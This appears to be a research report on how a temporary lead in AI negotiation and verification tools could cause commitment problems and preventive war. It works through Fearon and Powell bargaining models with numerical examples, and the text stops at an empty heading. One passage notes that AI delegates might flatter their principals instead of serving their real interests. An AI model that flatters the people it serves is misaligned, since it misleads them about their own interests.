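# Commitment problems created by a temporary lead in AI bargaining and verification tools

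## What are the tools, and what is a commitment problem?

In bargaining between states, a commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one of them will have reason to break it once its position improves. A temporary lead in artificial intelligence could create such a problem. Suppose two rival states are negotiating a treaty that limits the weapons and large computing centres each may build. One has far better AI advisers, which predict how the other side will respond to an offer and draft clauses accordingly, and far better AI inspectors, which could check whether either side is cheating. Both governments expect the gap to last about two years. The leading state has a reason to settle now, on terms it could not get later. Its rival has a reason to stall, and to worry about the terms it might accept before it catches up.

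Bargaining tools are AI systems that forecast, plan, advise negotiators, draft terms or negotiate on a party's behalf. Verification tools are AI systems that check whether a party is keeping an agreement. In this report, the Leader is the state ahead in these tools, together with its companies, and the Laggards are the states behind it. The Leader's temporary advantage is its tool lead. Hardly anyone has studied how a lead in either kind of tool would affect a negotiation between rivals. A small literature covers the tools, mostly written by people who want them built, and a much older one covers why bargaining between states breaks down. Most of what we can say about the Leader and the Laggards is inferred from combining the two.

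### Bargaining tools

Forecasting has come furthest. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best human forecasters, or "superforecasters", could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems now compete with them. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. Governments have begun to buy such services. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British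 forecasting start-up, has worked for the British government.

A negotiator mostly wants to know what will happen if she offers a certain clause or walks out, and AI systems are weaker at these conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tests about a year earlier had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

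Other tools are closer to designs than to products. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published the fullest descriptions. Its *Design sketches* (2026) proposes a scenario planner. The user describes a situation and a possible move, and the system simulates what follows hundreds of times with simulated actors, then reports which outcomes recur and where small changes matter. Forethought thinks a basic version is feasible with current models, but its scenarios would be hard to validate because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. *Design sketches* also proposes automated analysis of open sources, which would infer an actor's likely motives from public records. This would work least well when the other side hides the most information.

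Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026) proposes AI delegates for the negotiation itself. A delegate would read the background documents and question its principal (the person or government it works for) when unsure what the principal wanted. It would model the other side, choose a strategy, and return with a draft deal and an explanation of what the principal would have to give up to get more. The delegates would talk through a neutral mediating system, which could receive each side's secrets without passing them on. A party would still sometimes gain by lying to the mediator. Forethought cites impossibility theorems on this point and aims only for a design in which lying seldom helps.

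People can already try out AI delegates on small matters. Forethought concedes that high-stakes use requires security that does not exist today, and that nobody has solved the problem of making a system serve its principal's real interests instead of flattering the principal. It also expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. For the next few years, then, a state with a lead in bargaining tools would probably still send human negotiators, equipped with better forecasts and drafts.

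The forecasting market suggests that such a lead might be short, since Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems. The firms in that market compete openly, however, and a government that kept its best system secret might hold a lead for longer. A lead based on wealth need not close at all. Forethought warns that if performance keeps rising with spending on computing, the actors who can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre the rest. The treaty case assumes a two-year gap, but a poorer Laggard might reasonably doubt that the gap would close so soon.

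### Verification tools

An old difficulty in arms control is that a state may have to show inspectors things it has good reason to hide in order to prove that it is keeping a treaty. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests using an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak. The 2026 sketch of coordination tools describes a more exact procedure. Two organisations, A and B, jointly hire an AI auditor and agree in advance on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of A's records and asks for whatever seems to be missing. It then sends both parties a report that answers the questions, describes how good its access was, and notes any attempts to distort its findings. Afterwards the operator deletes A's data. B learns only what is in the report, for example that A has trained no model above the agreed size.

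No one has such an auditor ready for a treaty. Forethought calls the technology difficult because useful versions must be very reliable, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits or with supply chains. The auditor would have to be much better to handle an institution, such as a rival state, that actively manipulates its records, perhaps with AI. More ambitious versions would let each side confirm what the auditor's hardware is running, so no one would need to trust the operator.

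The two families of tools may also develop at different speeds. Forethought's series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), groups automated negotiation with coordination technology but puts confidential monitoring under assurance and privacy. A state could lead in one and trail in the other. On present evidence, a Leader would have an advantage in bargaining advice years before it had an inspector that anyone else would accept. This order is awkward because the Leader could press for a treaty before it could offer a good way to verify it.

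### Why some deal should beat war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the puzzle from which most of the modern theory starts. Wars recur even though both sides lose lives and money that they could have kept by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from reaching that agreement. Pointing out that a government expected to gain more than it lost, or that no world authority stood in its way, does little to explain this.

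In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in total, such as territory or, in the treaty case, all the rights and limits under negotiation. A state's war payoff is what it expects from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the stakes, minus its costs. In our example, the Leader would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1 in the same units as the stakes.

- The Leader's war payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5.
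- The Laggard's war payoff is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3.

The two payoffs add up to 0.8 because war would destroy the other 0.2. The Leader prefers any peaceful share above 0.5 to fighting. The Laggard prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves the Leader less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the Leader between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war to A and B are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width equals the combined costs.

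Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that even a state certain to lose a war has some leverage, because its enemy would still suffer losses in winning. If the Leader's chance of winning were 1 instead of 0.6, its war payoff would be 0.9, and the Laggard could still hold out for up to 0.1. An unfair starting split does not by itself lead to war. If the Leader started with 0.75, the Laggard would rather fight than accept its 0.25, but the Leader would rather retreat to just under 0.7 than fight for 0.5, so the split would change without a war.

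The result requires that governments not enjoy gambling with their own survival and that the stakes be divisible. Fearon grants that an indivisible prize, such as a throne with two claimants, could in principle cause a war, but he thinks this is rarely the obstacle, because states can add payments or link one issue to another. A treaty with dozens of clauses looks easy to divide. Slantchev raises a more serious worry, that the simple model treats peace as free. If states can maintain a settlement only by paying for large armed forces year after year, there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war.

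The range also doesn't determine where within it the parties will settle. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and with full information it asks for everything up to the other's limit, here 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the outcome can depend on bargaining skill, the ability to get a better deal without any change in war payoffs. Whether AI advice could also change the 0.6 is a separate and important question.

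### Why bargaining still fails

Fearon finds two main reasons why states fail to settle within the range. The first is private information, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. He notes that lawsuits work the same way. A customer who slipped in a shop and the shop's owner would both save money by settling out of court. But each knows things about the case that the other does not, and each gains by sounding surer than he is, so neither believes the other and they go to court. In the treaty case, suppose that the Laggard has a secret weapon and believes that the Leader's chance of winning is only 0.3. The Laggard then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, while the Leader still expects 0.5. These add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no split will satisfy both.

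The Laggard may not be able to tell the Leader about the weapon credibly without helping the Leader counter it. Fearon illustrates this problem with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia prevent a Japanese victory. In theory, an AI auditor that answers one agreed question and reveals nothing else would ease this difficulty.

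The commitment problem is the second reason, and it can arise without any secrets. For example, a small firm might gladly pay for an apprentice's training if she then stayed for three years at a modest wage, and she might gladly accept. But both know that once trained she could earn more elsewhere and would leave, so the firm never makes the offer and both are worse off. Her position will improve and nothing binds her to stay, which is enough to prevent the deal even if she is honest. Between states, the same problem comes from a power shift, a change over time in the two sides' war payoffs. The side whose payoff is rising can promise not to use its later strength, but no court will enforce that promise. Fearon shows that if the shift is large enough relative to the costs of war, the declining side may prefer to fight at once.

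In the treaty case, each side could doubt the other. The Laggards may reopen the terms once they have caught up, and the Leader may exploit its advantage in advisers and inspectors while it is ahead. One response is lock-in, which means fixing the terms now in a form that is hard to undo after the Laggards catch up. Lock-in removes the Leader's worry about reneging, but a Laggard with worse advisers should fear it. Forethought has a more general worry about tools for making binding commitments. They might set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or let humanity lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them.

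### Preventive and preemptive action

When bargaining fails in this way, a state may act early for either of two motives. Preventive action is force or sabotage used now to avoid a worse position later. A state may take preventive action even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because in Fearon's account the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival is stronger. Preemptive action is force used because an attack by the other side seems imminent. In that case, the advantage of striking first matters more than any long-run trend in power.

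Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose the Leader's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if the Laggard does. The Leader will give up its first strike only for a share of at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, while the Laggard will give up its own only if the Leader's share is at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. No split satisfies both, even though each would prefer peace to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. Fearon doubts that this logic often causes wars by itself, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason so starkly. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other failures more dangerous.

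The outcome of the treaty case depends first on which of these numbers a tool lead changes. If better advice only shifts the split between 0.5 and 0.7, a Laggard that signs on poor terms still does better than by fighting. If it changes the 0.6, the theory of power shifts applies, and the question is how large and fast the shift must be before war becomes rational. The outcome also depends on how much a better adviser gains in negotiations, because that determines what the Leader would gain by locking in terms before the two years run out and what the Laggards would lose by signing. Instead of signing, the Laggards might wait, refuse, or sabotage the programme that gives the Leader its edge. Possible remedies include inspectors built by the Leader, which are useful only if the Laggards can trust them. The Leader could also practise strategic restraint, limiting its own later use of power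 so that others accept its lead, but it would need institutions strong enough to enforce those limits. Or it could share the tools early, which might either remove the danger or only change its form.

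## When does an expected shift in power lead to war?

A state that expects to grow weaker can try to use its present strength to bargain for good terms. It has reason to fight if its rival cannot concede enough, or soon enough, to make peace worth more than a war now. A two-period model is enough to show when this happens. The one below simplifies Fearon's model of preventive war, and its numbers are only illustrations.

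### A model with two periods

The Leader and the Laggard divide one unit of value in each of two periods, so they have 2 units to share if they stay at peace. In the first period, the Leader would win a war with a high probability, *p*<sub>H</sub>. By the second period, the Laggard has caught up, and the Leader's probability of winning has dropped to a low value, *p*<sub>L</sub>. Both sides know this from the start. The winner of a war in the first period takes all the value from both periods. Each side's loss from fighting is counted once, *c*<sub>L</sub> for the Leader and *c*<sub>G</sub> for the Laggard.

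To decide whether to fight, the Leader works backwards from the second period.

- **Second period.** One unit remains. The Laggard would expect 1 − *p*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>G</sub> from a war and will accept nothing less in peace. The Leader can therefore get at most *p*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>G</sub>.
- **First period, if the Leader keeps the peace.** The most the Laggard can hand over at once is the whole first unit. The best the Leader can hope for over both periods is 1 + *p*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>G</sub>.
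- **First period, if the Leader attacks.** It expects 2*p*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>.

So the Leader fights if 2*p*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub> > 1 + *p*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>G</sub>.

Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and the Leader's chance of winning now is 0.8. Attacking now is then worth 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the Leader. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.5, the best peace is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 to it, so the two sides can settle. If its chance will fall to 0.3, the best peace is worth only 1.4, so the Leader attacks. It will do so whenever its chance will fall below 0.4.

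The same condition can be written as *p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub> > (1 − *p*<sub>H</sub>) + *c*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>G</sub>. The left side is the drop in the Leader's chance of winning. The right side is the Leader's extra gain from taking all of the first unit, instead of the 0.8 it would get on average from war, plus the costs both sides save by not fighting. With these numbers the right side is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the Leader prefers war only if its chance of winning will drop by more than 0.4.

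A Leader that starts with a 0.6 chance of winning, as in the treaty case, never fights in this model. War would be worth 1.1 to it, and peace could be worth 1.1 even if the Leader's chance of winning later fell to zero. The Leader's strong period accounts for half of everything at stake in the model, so a large concession in that period can make up for a large loss later. If the weak period lasted much longer than the strong one, the same concession would matter far less.

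### Why the Leader does not believe a generous promise

When the Leader's chance of winning falls to 0.3, some deals would leave both sides better off than war. War gives the Leader 1.5 and the Laggard 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, a total of 1.8 out of a possible 2. If the Laggard instead offered the whole first unit and 0.6 of the second, the Leader would get 1.6 and the Laggard 0.4, so each would gain 0.1 by avoiding war.

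In the second period, however, the Laggard could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, while its promise leaves it only 0.4. It will therefore demand at least 0.6, and the Leader will give way because it would expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war. The Leader can foresee this in the first period, so it values the Laggard's promise of 0.6 at no more than 0.4 and attacks.

In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and war happens partly because they agree about who is stronger. His main illustration is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and the Austrians feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to avoid an attack by promising restraint there, but the promise would not have been credible, because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia had grown stronger.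 Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

Better forecasting would not remove a commitment problem caused by an expected shift in power, and it could make the problem arise sooner. If AI tools gave both governments an accurate forecast of a coming shift, the declining side would have more time to act on it. Powell (2006) describes a related case from the 1930s in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of growing concessions to find out. War came as British leaders grew more confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy.

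### Conditions for longer rivalries

Fearon's own model has no final period. State A is rising and state B is declining. A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> at first and *p*<sub>2</sub> ever after. Both discount the future by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a unit in the next period is worth δ units today. In each period A makes a demand, which B accepts or answers with war at a cost of *c*<sub>B</sub>. B attacks in the first period if

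δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)².

A small expected shift in power can be enough to cause war. Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning is initially 0.4, and B would lose the equivalent of one period's stakes by fighting. The right side is then 0.01, and B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 0.46. The threshold is low partly because B bears the loss from war only once, while the stakes recur every period, so the loss matters little to a patient state.

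Another assumption is that A makes all the demands, which leaves B with the worst deal it would accept after the shift. The two-period model instead gave the declining Leader the best deal its rival would accept. Suppose we change only this, so that the Leader gets just its war payoff of *p*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub> in the second period. The fall from 0.8 to 0.5, which was safe before, then leads to war, because peace is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the Leader and war is worth 1.5. A Leader that expected to lose its bargaining skill along with some of its military edge would have more reason to fight than one that expected to keep its skill.

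Powell gave a more general condition, which guarantees trouble whoever makes the offers. Let *M*(*t*) be the payoff that a side can guarantee itself from period *t* onwards, whatever the other side does. Here that means its payoff from war. Let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. If side 1 is the one growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)].

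War happens when the shift in power, measured by the growth in side 1's guaranteed payoff, is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side has received its guaranteed payoff.

The condition gives the right result in both cases of the two-period example (taking δ as 1). The Laggard can guarantee itself 0.3 in the first period, and the surplus is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the Leader's chance falls to 0.3, the Laggard's guaranteed payoff rises by 0.3 to 0.6, which is more than the surplus, and there is war. If the Leader's chance falls only to 0.5, the Laggard's guaranteed payoff rises by 0.1 to 0.4, which is less than the surplus, and there is peace. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) offers another way to read this result, which is to add what the declining side can secure now to what the rising side will be able to secure next. In the war case the sum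 is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, which exceeds the 2 units available.

Powell's condition for war between very patient states is Δ(1 − *d*) > *d* when war permanently destroys a share *d* of the stakes, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning. If war destroyed a fifth of the stakes, the chance of winning would have to change by more than 0.25 to meet this condition. Fearon's version treats the damage as a one-time loss, so it makes the condition for preventive war look easier to meet than it would be between states that can do each other permanent harm.

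### The temporarily strong bargainer

Powell describes the declining side as "temporarily strong". The resources available in one period are often too small to satisfy it, and by the time later transfers are due, its rival will be strong enough to withhold them. The declining side therefore uses its power to lock in a better payoff while it still can.

Powell finds this pattern, which does not require armies, in several models that other scholars built for different purposes. In one, a rich elite launches a coup during an economic crisis because the poor majority in government cannot commit to keeping taxes low after the crisis. In another, rebels fight a weak government because it will soon be strong again. In a model by Rui de Figueiredo, a party that seldom holds office uses a rare win to protect its policies with procedures that make the policies worse but are hard for its opponents to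 undo. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single spending items, when they were politically weak. Powell thinks the direct evidence for his mechanism is strongest in this legislative setting. A state with a temporary lead in AI bargaining and verification tools is in a similar position to the party in de Figueiredo's model, and it too might try procedure before force.

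Powell also argues that preemption involves a shift in power, because a state that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so. In the earlier first-strike example, a Leader that held back would reduce its chance of winning by 0.3, more than the combined costs of 0.2.

Concessions can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly, in Fearon's account, because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. A treaty that limits large computing centres has this feature, because accepting a lower limit today weakens a state in the next negotiation. Fearon later showed that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only a little, since the stronger side then asks for a bit more each time and the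 weaker side keeps giving way. War requires a jump in the balance, and in Powell's version, where war does lasting damage, the size of the jump needed depends on who has the bargaining power. If the rising state has all of it, a jump of any size can be enough, but if the declining state has it, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of the stakes. By this logic, a limit on computing would be more dangerous if a state needed some particular amount of computing to build a much better system.

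### Slow declines

Fearon's and Powell's conditions for war both depend on how much power shifts from one period to the next, so a slow decline can go on without ever meeting them. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after some delay.

A longer version of the two-period model illustrates why, though the arithmetic is not Krainin's. Suppose the two sides divide one unit a month for 100 months, and each would lose 5 units in total if they fought. The Leader's chance of winning starts at 0.8 and drops by one percentage point a month. War now is worth 100 × 0.8 − 5 = 75 to the Leader. If the Leader looks only one month ahead, peace seems better, because it could take all of this month's unit and then as much as 99 × 0.79 + 5 = 83.21 of the rest, or 84.21 in total. But in thirty months its chance of winning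 will be 0.5. Even if the Laggard gave up every unit until then, the Leader could get at most 70 × 0.5 + 5 = 40 of what remained, or 70 in total. That is less than 75, so the Leader would do better to fight now than to accept any arrangement that kept the peace for thirty months. Yet the shift in any single month never exceeds the surplus of 10.

War may come late if a state's power declines slowly at first and then quickly. The state can accept good terms for a while and attack before the rapid decline begins.

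### What the models assume about war

All these models treat war as a single event that settles everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars don't settle everything. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory for either side. If the loser survives and keeps growing, the declining state has fought a war and still faces the shift it wanted to prevent. They conclude that theorists have not explained how fighting resolves the commitment problem.

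Their own model represents war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. Large and rapid shifts of power are not enough to cause war in this model. Peace fails when neither side can credibly threaten to fight long enough to make a surprise attack unattractive, because both would want to settle as soon as possible. As the fighting uses up what there is to win, such threats become more credible, and peace becomes possible again. Their formal result concerns first-strike advantages, although they expect it to apply more widely. The objection seems strong for a tool lead because AI knowledge is hard to destroy. A Leader that won a limited war might find that the Laggard's researchers had caught up anyway. War would then secure less than 2*p*<sub>H</sub> in the two-period model, making preventive war less attractive than the formula suggests.

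The models leave out the cost of the forces that states usually need to deter an attack, and this cost can make war more likely. In a further model, Powell shows that at least one side will prefer war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of the two states' resources than they spend on arms each period. For example, this would be true if a war would destroy a fifth of their resources and their armed forces absorb a quarter. The result holds even when power isn't shifting and surprise brings no advantage. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower apparently thought that the United States could deter an attack. But he feared the cost of doing so indefinitely, and wrote that the country might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate." A Leader whose rivals were catching up could face similar costs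 if it had to spend ever more on computing and defences to stay safe.

### Does the rising state attack, or the declining one?

Power-transition theory predates these models. A. F. K. Organski, who founded it in the 1950s, expected major war when a dissatisfied challenger caught up with the dominant state and fought to replace it. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler argued that uneven growth between the two most powerful nations explains major wars better than the balance of power or collective security does.

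In the bargaining account, the challenger has no obvious reason to start this war, because its terms will improve if it waits. The declining state has the stronger incentive to act early. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) describes the realist position that, on strict logic, a dominant power in decline should attack its challenger early as a prudent long-term policy.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes how a rising state may also choose to fight. If a weaker state's growth depends on a powerful one that cannot promise not to exploit its dominant economic position, the weaker state may fight even while it is rising, because victory would let it invest its resources more efficiently. A Laggard that the Leader could cut off from advanced chips might reason in this way. It is also hard to tell from the historical record which side wanted a war. The political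 scientist Levy notes that a declining state may try to provoke its rival into moving first, to shift the blame. On his account, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. He also notes that a limited shift in power can trigger preventive action even if the rising state does not overtake its rival.

The statistical evidence is divided, partly because different studies test different claims. Woosang Kim extended power-transition theory to 1648–1815 and found strong support for the claim that war is more likely when rival sides, counting their allies, are roughly equal in power. This finding does not show who attacked whom, and equality has no special role in the bargaining models. In the two-period example, the Leader's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to exactly 0.5 without a war.

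*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) comes closer to testing the bargaining account. Earlier studies struggled because they needed to measure leaders' expectations but had data only on states' actual power. This one used a statistical model's predictions of future power as a proxy for those expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This is the direction Fearon's model implies. However, an association across many pairs of states does not show how much of any given war the mechanism explains, and the statistical model's forecasts may differ from what leaders believed.

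Scholars disagree about how often power shifts lead to war. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, assembled his own data on wars since 1648 and found no support for power-transition theory or for rationalist theories of war. He concluded that rising and dominant powers went to war far more often for standing than for security or material interest. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. These judgements depend heavily on how a scholar reads motives, because a government that fears losing its rank might be classed as fighting for standing or as fighting a preventive war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* reports that power shifts have led to war only sometimes, and that declining authoritarian leaders chose preventive war but democracies never did. If that pattern still holds, the risk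 of war depends on the Leader's form of government as well as its chances of winning.

Powell suggests that uneven economic growth changes military power too little to cause war through his mechanism, though he admits that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, which the United States never saw as security threats even though both were growing quickly relative to it. The article argues that dangerous shifts come from deliberate decisions, such as the decision to build nuclear weapons. A government's decision to build much better AI would also be deliberate, and its rivals might not see it.

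### The two phases of a temporary lead

In most preventive-war models, power shifts in one direction, from a declining state to a rising one. A temporary lead grows and then disappears, so each side declines in turn. Nobody seems to have analyzed this case for AI tools. The 100-month model can give a rough idea, assuming a tool lead changes the chance of winning a war. Suppose each side starts with a 0.5 chance of winning. Once the Leader's new tools are in use, its chance rises to 0.7 for two years and then returns to 0.5.

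While the lead is opening, the Laggards are the declining side. War now is worth 100 × 0.5 − 5 = 45 to a Laggard. If the lead opens within a month, the Leader could give the Laggard all of that month's unit and at most 99 × 0.3 + 5 = 34.7 afterward. The best peace is then worth 35.7, less than war, so the Laggard has a strong motive for preventive war. If the lead took twenty months to open and the Leader gave up everything in the meantime, the best peace would be worth 20 + 80 × 0.3 + 5 = 49, and the Laggard could wait.

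A Laggard that will catch up in two years can still have a motive to strike early, because the Leader could use a war, or the threat of one, at its peak to settle all the remaining months at once. If each month's terms followed that month's balance of power, the Laggard would wait. It would get 24 months at 0.3 and 76 at 0.5, a total of 45.2, which is just above the value of war. The possibility of a settlement imposed at the Leader's peak lowers the Laggard's best peace to 35.7. The Laggard's motive to strike early therefore depends less on how long the lead lasts than on whether the Leader could make the lead's results permanent.

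As the lead closes, the motive for preventive war shifts to the Leader. With two years of advantage left, war is worth 100 × 0.7 − 5 = 65 to it. If the Laggards conceded everything for those two years, peace would be worth 24 + 76 × 0.5 + 5 = 67, just enough to keep the Leader from attacking. A year later, with 88 months to go, war is worth 56.6 and the best peace is worth 12 + 38 + 5 = 55. The Laggards now have too little time to make sufficient concessions before they catch up, so an arrangement that looked good enough at the start would break down within the first year. War comes after a delay because the Leader's motive grows as the end of its lead approaches. Power-transition theorists would watch the Laggards at this stage, as challengers drawing level with the leading state, but in the bargaining model the Laggards benefit from another year of peace.

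These results hold only if the shift in power is large enough. If the tools raised the Leader's chance of winning from 0.5 only to 0.6, the Laggard's best peace in the opening phase would be worth 1 + 99 × 0.4 + 5 = 45.6, slightly more than war, so it would have no reason to attack. When war costs the two sides together a tenth of the total stakes, a tool lead has to shift the chance of winning by more than about ten percentage points to create a motive for preventive war.

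## Is a lead in AI advice a shift in power?

The earlier analysis of how a lead opens and closes assumed that AI tools change a state's chance of winning a war. Negotiation advice does not necessarily change that chance. An AI adviser that detects how badly a rival wants a particular clause can help a state win a better deal without strengthening anyone's army. If a lead consists only of this kind of bargaining skill, the prospect of losing it gives the Leader no reason to attack.

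### Losing skill but not strength

The calculation behind this claim is this reference's own, based on the two-period model. The Leader's chance of winning a war is 0.6 in both periods, and war costs each side 0.1. The Leader has better advisers in the first period, but by the second the Laggard has caught up or pulled ahead. The war payoffs limit the Leader's second-period share to between 0.5 and 0.7. With better advisers it might have got 0.7, so losing its lead can at worst reduce its share to 0.5.

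- War in the first period is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the Leader. If it expects only 0.5 later, it needs at least 0.6 now to prefer peace.
- War in the first period is worth 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the Laggard. It expects 0.5 later, so it needs at least 0.2 now, which leaves up to 0.8 for the Leader.

Both sides therefore prefer peace if the Leader's first-period share is between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the Leader gets 1.2 in total and the Laggard gets 0.8, each 0.1 more than it would get by fighting. In general, the Leader needs a first-period share of *p*, its chance of winning. Since *p* is never more than 1, the Laggard can always concede that much.

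The Laggard is easier to deal with if it expects better terms later, because it will accept worse ones now. If the Leader were going to keep its skill, it could get at most 0.6 now and 0.7 later. If it is going to lose its skill, it can get up to 0.8 now and 0.5 later. The Leader's total is 1.3 either way.

The length of the Leader's weakness in bargaining also makes no difference. In the 100-month model, with its chance of winning fixed at 0.6, war at the start is worth 55 to the Leader. If it loses all its bargaining skill after 24 months, war is still worth 76 × 0.6 − 5 = 40.6 over the remaining months, so it can insist on that much. To match the 55, it needs only 14.4 units from the first 24 months, or 0.6 a month, whereas a Leader that was losing strength needed everything for two years.

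Powell's general condition for war gives the same result, because a better adviser for the rival cannot reduce what a state can get by fighting. But skill matters once power is shifting for some other reason. A Leader that starts with a 0.8 chance of winning would fight if it expected its strength to drop by 0.4. If it also expected to lose its skill, a drop of 0.2 would be enough.

The result assumes that each side knows the other's war payoff, and this assumption can fail without any shift in power. If war would cost the Laggard only 0.05, it will accept a first-period share for the Leader of up to 0.75. A Leader that doesn't know this, and whose advisers tell it to hold out for 0.8, may get a war. Powell notes that a state unsure of its rival's strength usually does best to make an offer that carries some risk of rejection. Better advisers might estimate the most a rival will accept more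 accurately, or might tempt a government to make demands closer to that limit.

The model also treats each state as a single actor. But Powell shows that a government may fight when a settlement would be better for its country, if winning a war would improve its chances of staying in office. Suppose a Laggard would win with probability 0.4, war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, and the faction out of office gets a fifth of what the country has. Suppose also that the government has a 30 percent chance of surviving a settlement. If victory would raise that chance above about 70 percent, the government will reject any deal the Leader would offer. A government that signs visibly poor terms might face odds like these, so an AI adviser that secures terms too favorable to the Leader could cause trouble in the Laggard's domestic politics.

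### When the same AI helps in war

The no-war result otherwise depends on war payoffs staying the same. These may change if the AI that advises negotiators also improves war planning, intelligence or cyber operations, alters the costs of war, or helps win terms that make one side stronger later. The result may also fail if the Laggards wrongly believe that the AI has one of these effects.

Advice and war planning are likely to overlap, because general-purpose AI can do both. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost the same and both sectors depend on the technology. A system that simulates how a foreign ministry will answer an offer could probably also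 simulate how a general staff will answer an attack.

It is less clear how much such a system would help an army. In a chapter in the same collection, James Fearon, whose model of preventive war the previous section used, points out that war planners have almost no real test data, so a government could hardly tell whether an AI's forecasts of a battle were better than the old ones or badly misleading. Carrying out good ideas also depends on factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting aims. Cyber operations seem more promising to him. If one side could find every intrusion in its own systems and also disable its rival's communications and targeting, its conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least in the short run, though he does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could be confident that a complicated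 operation would work, and he thinks this might make attacks a little less likely.

### When AI changes the cost of war

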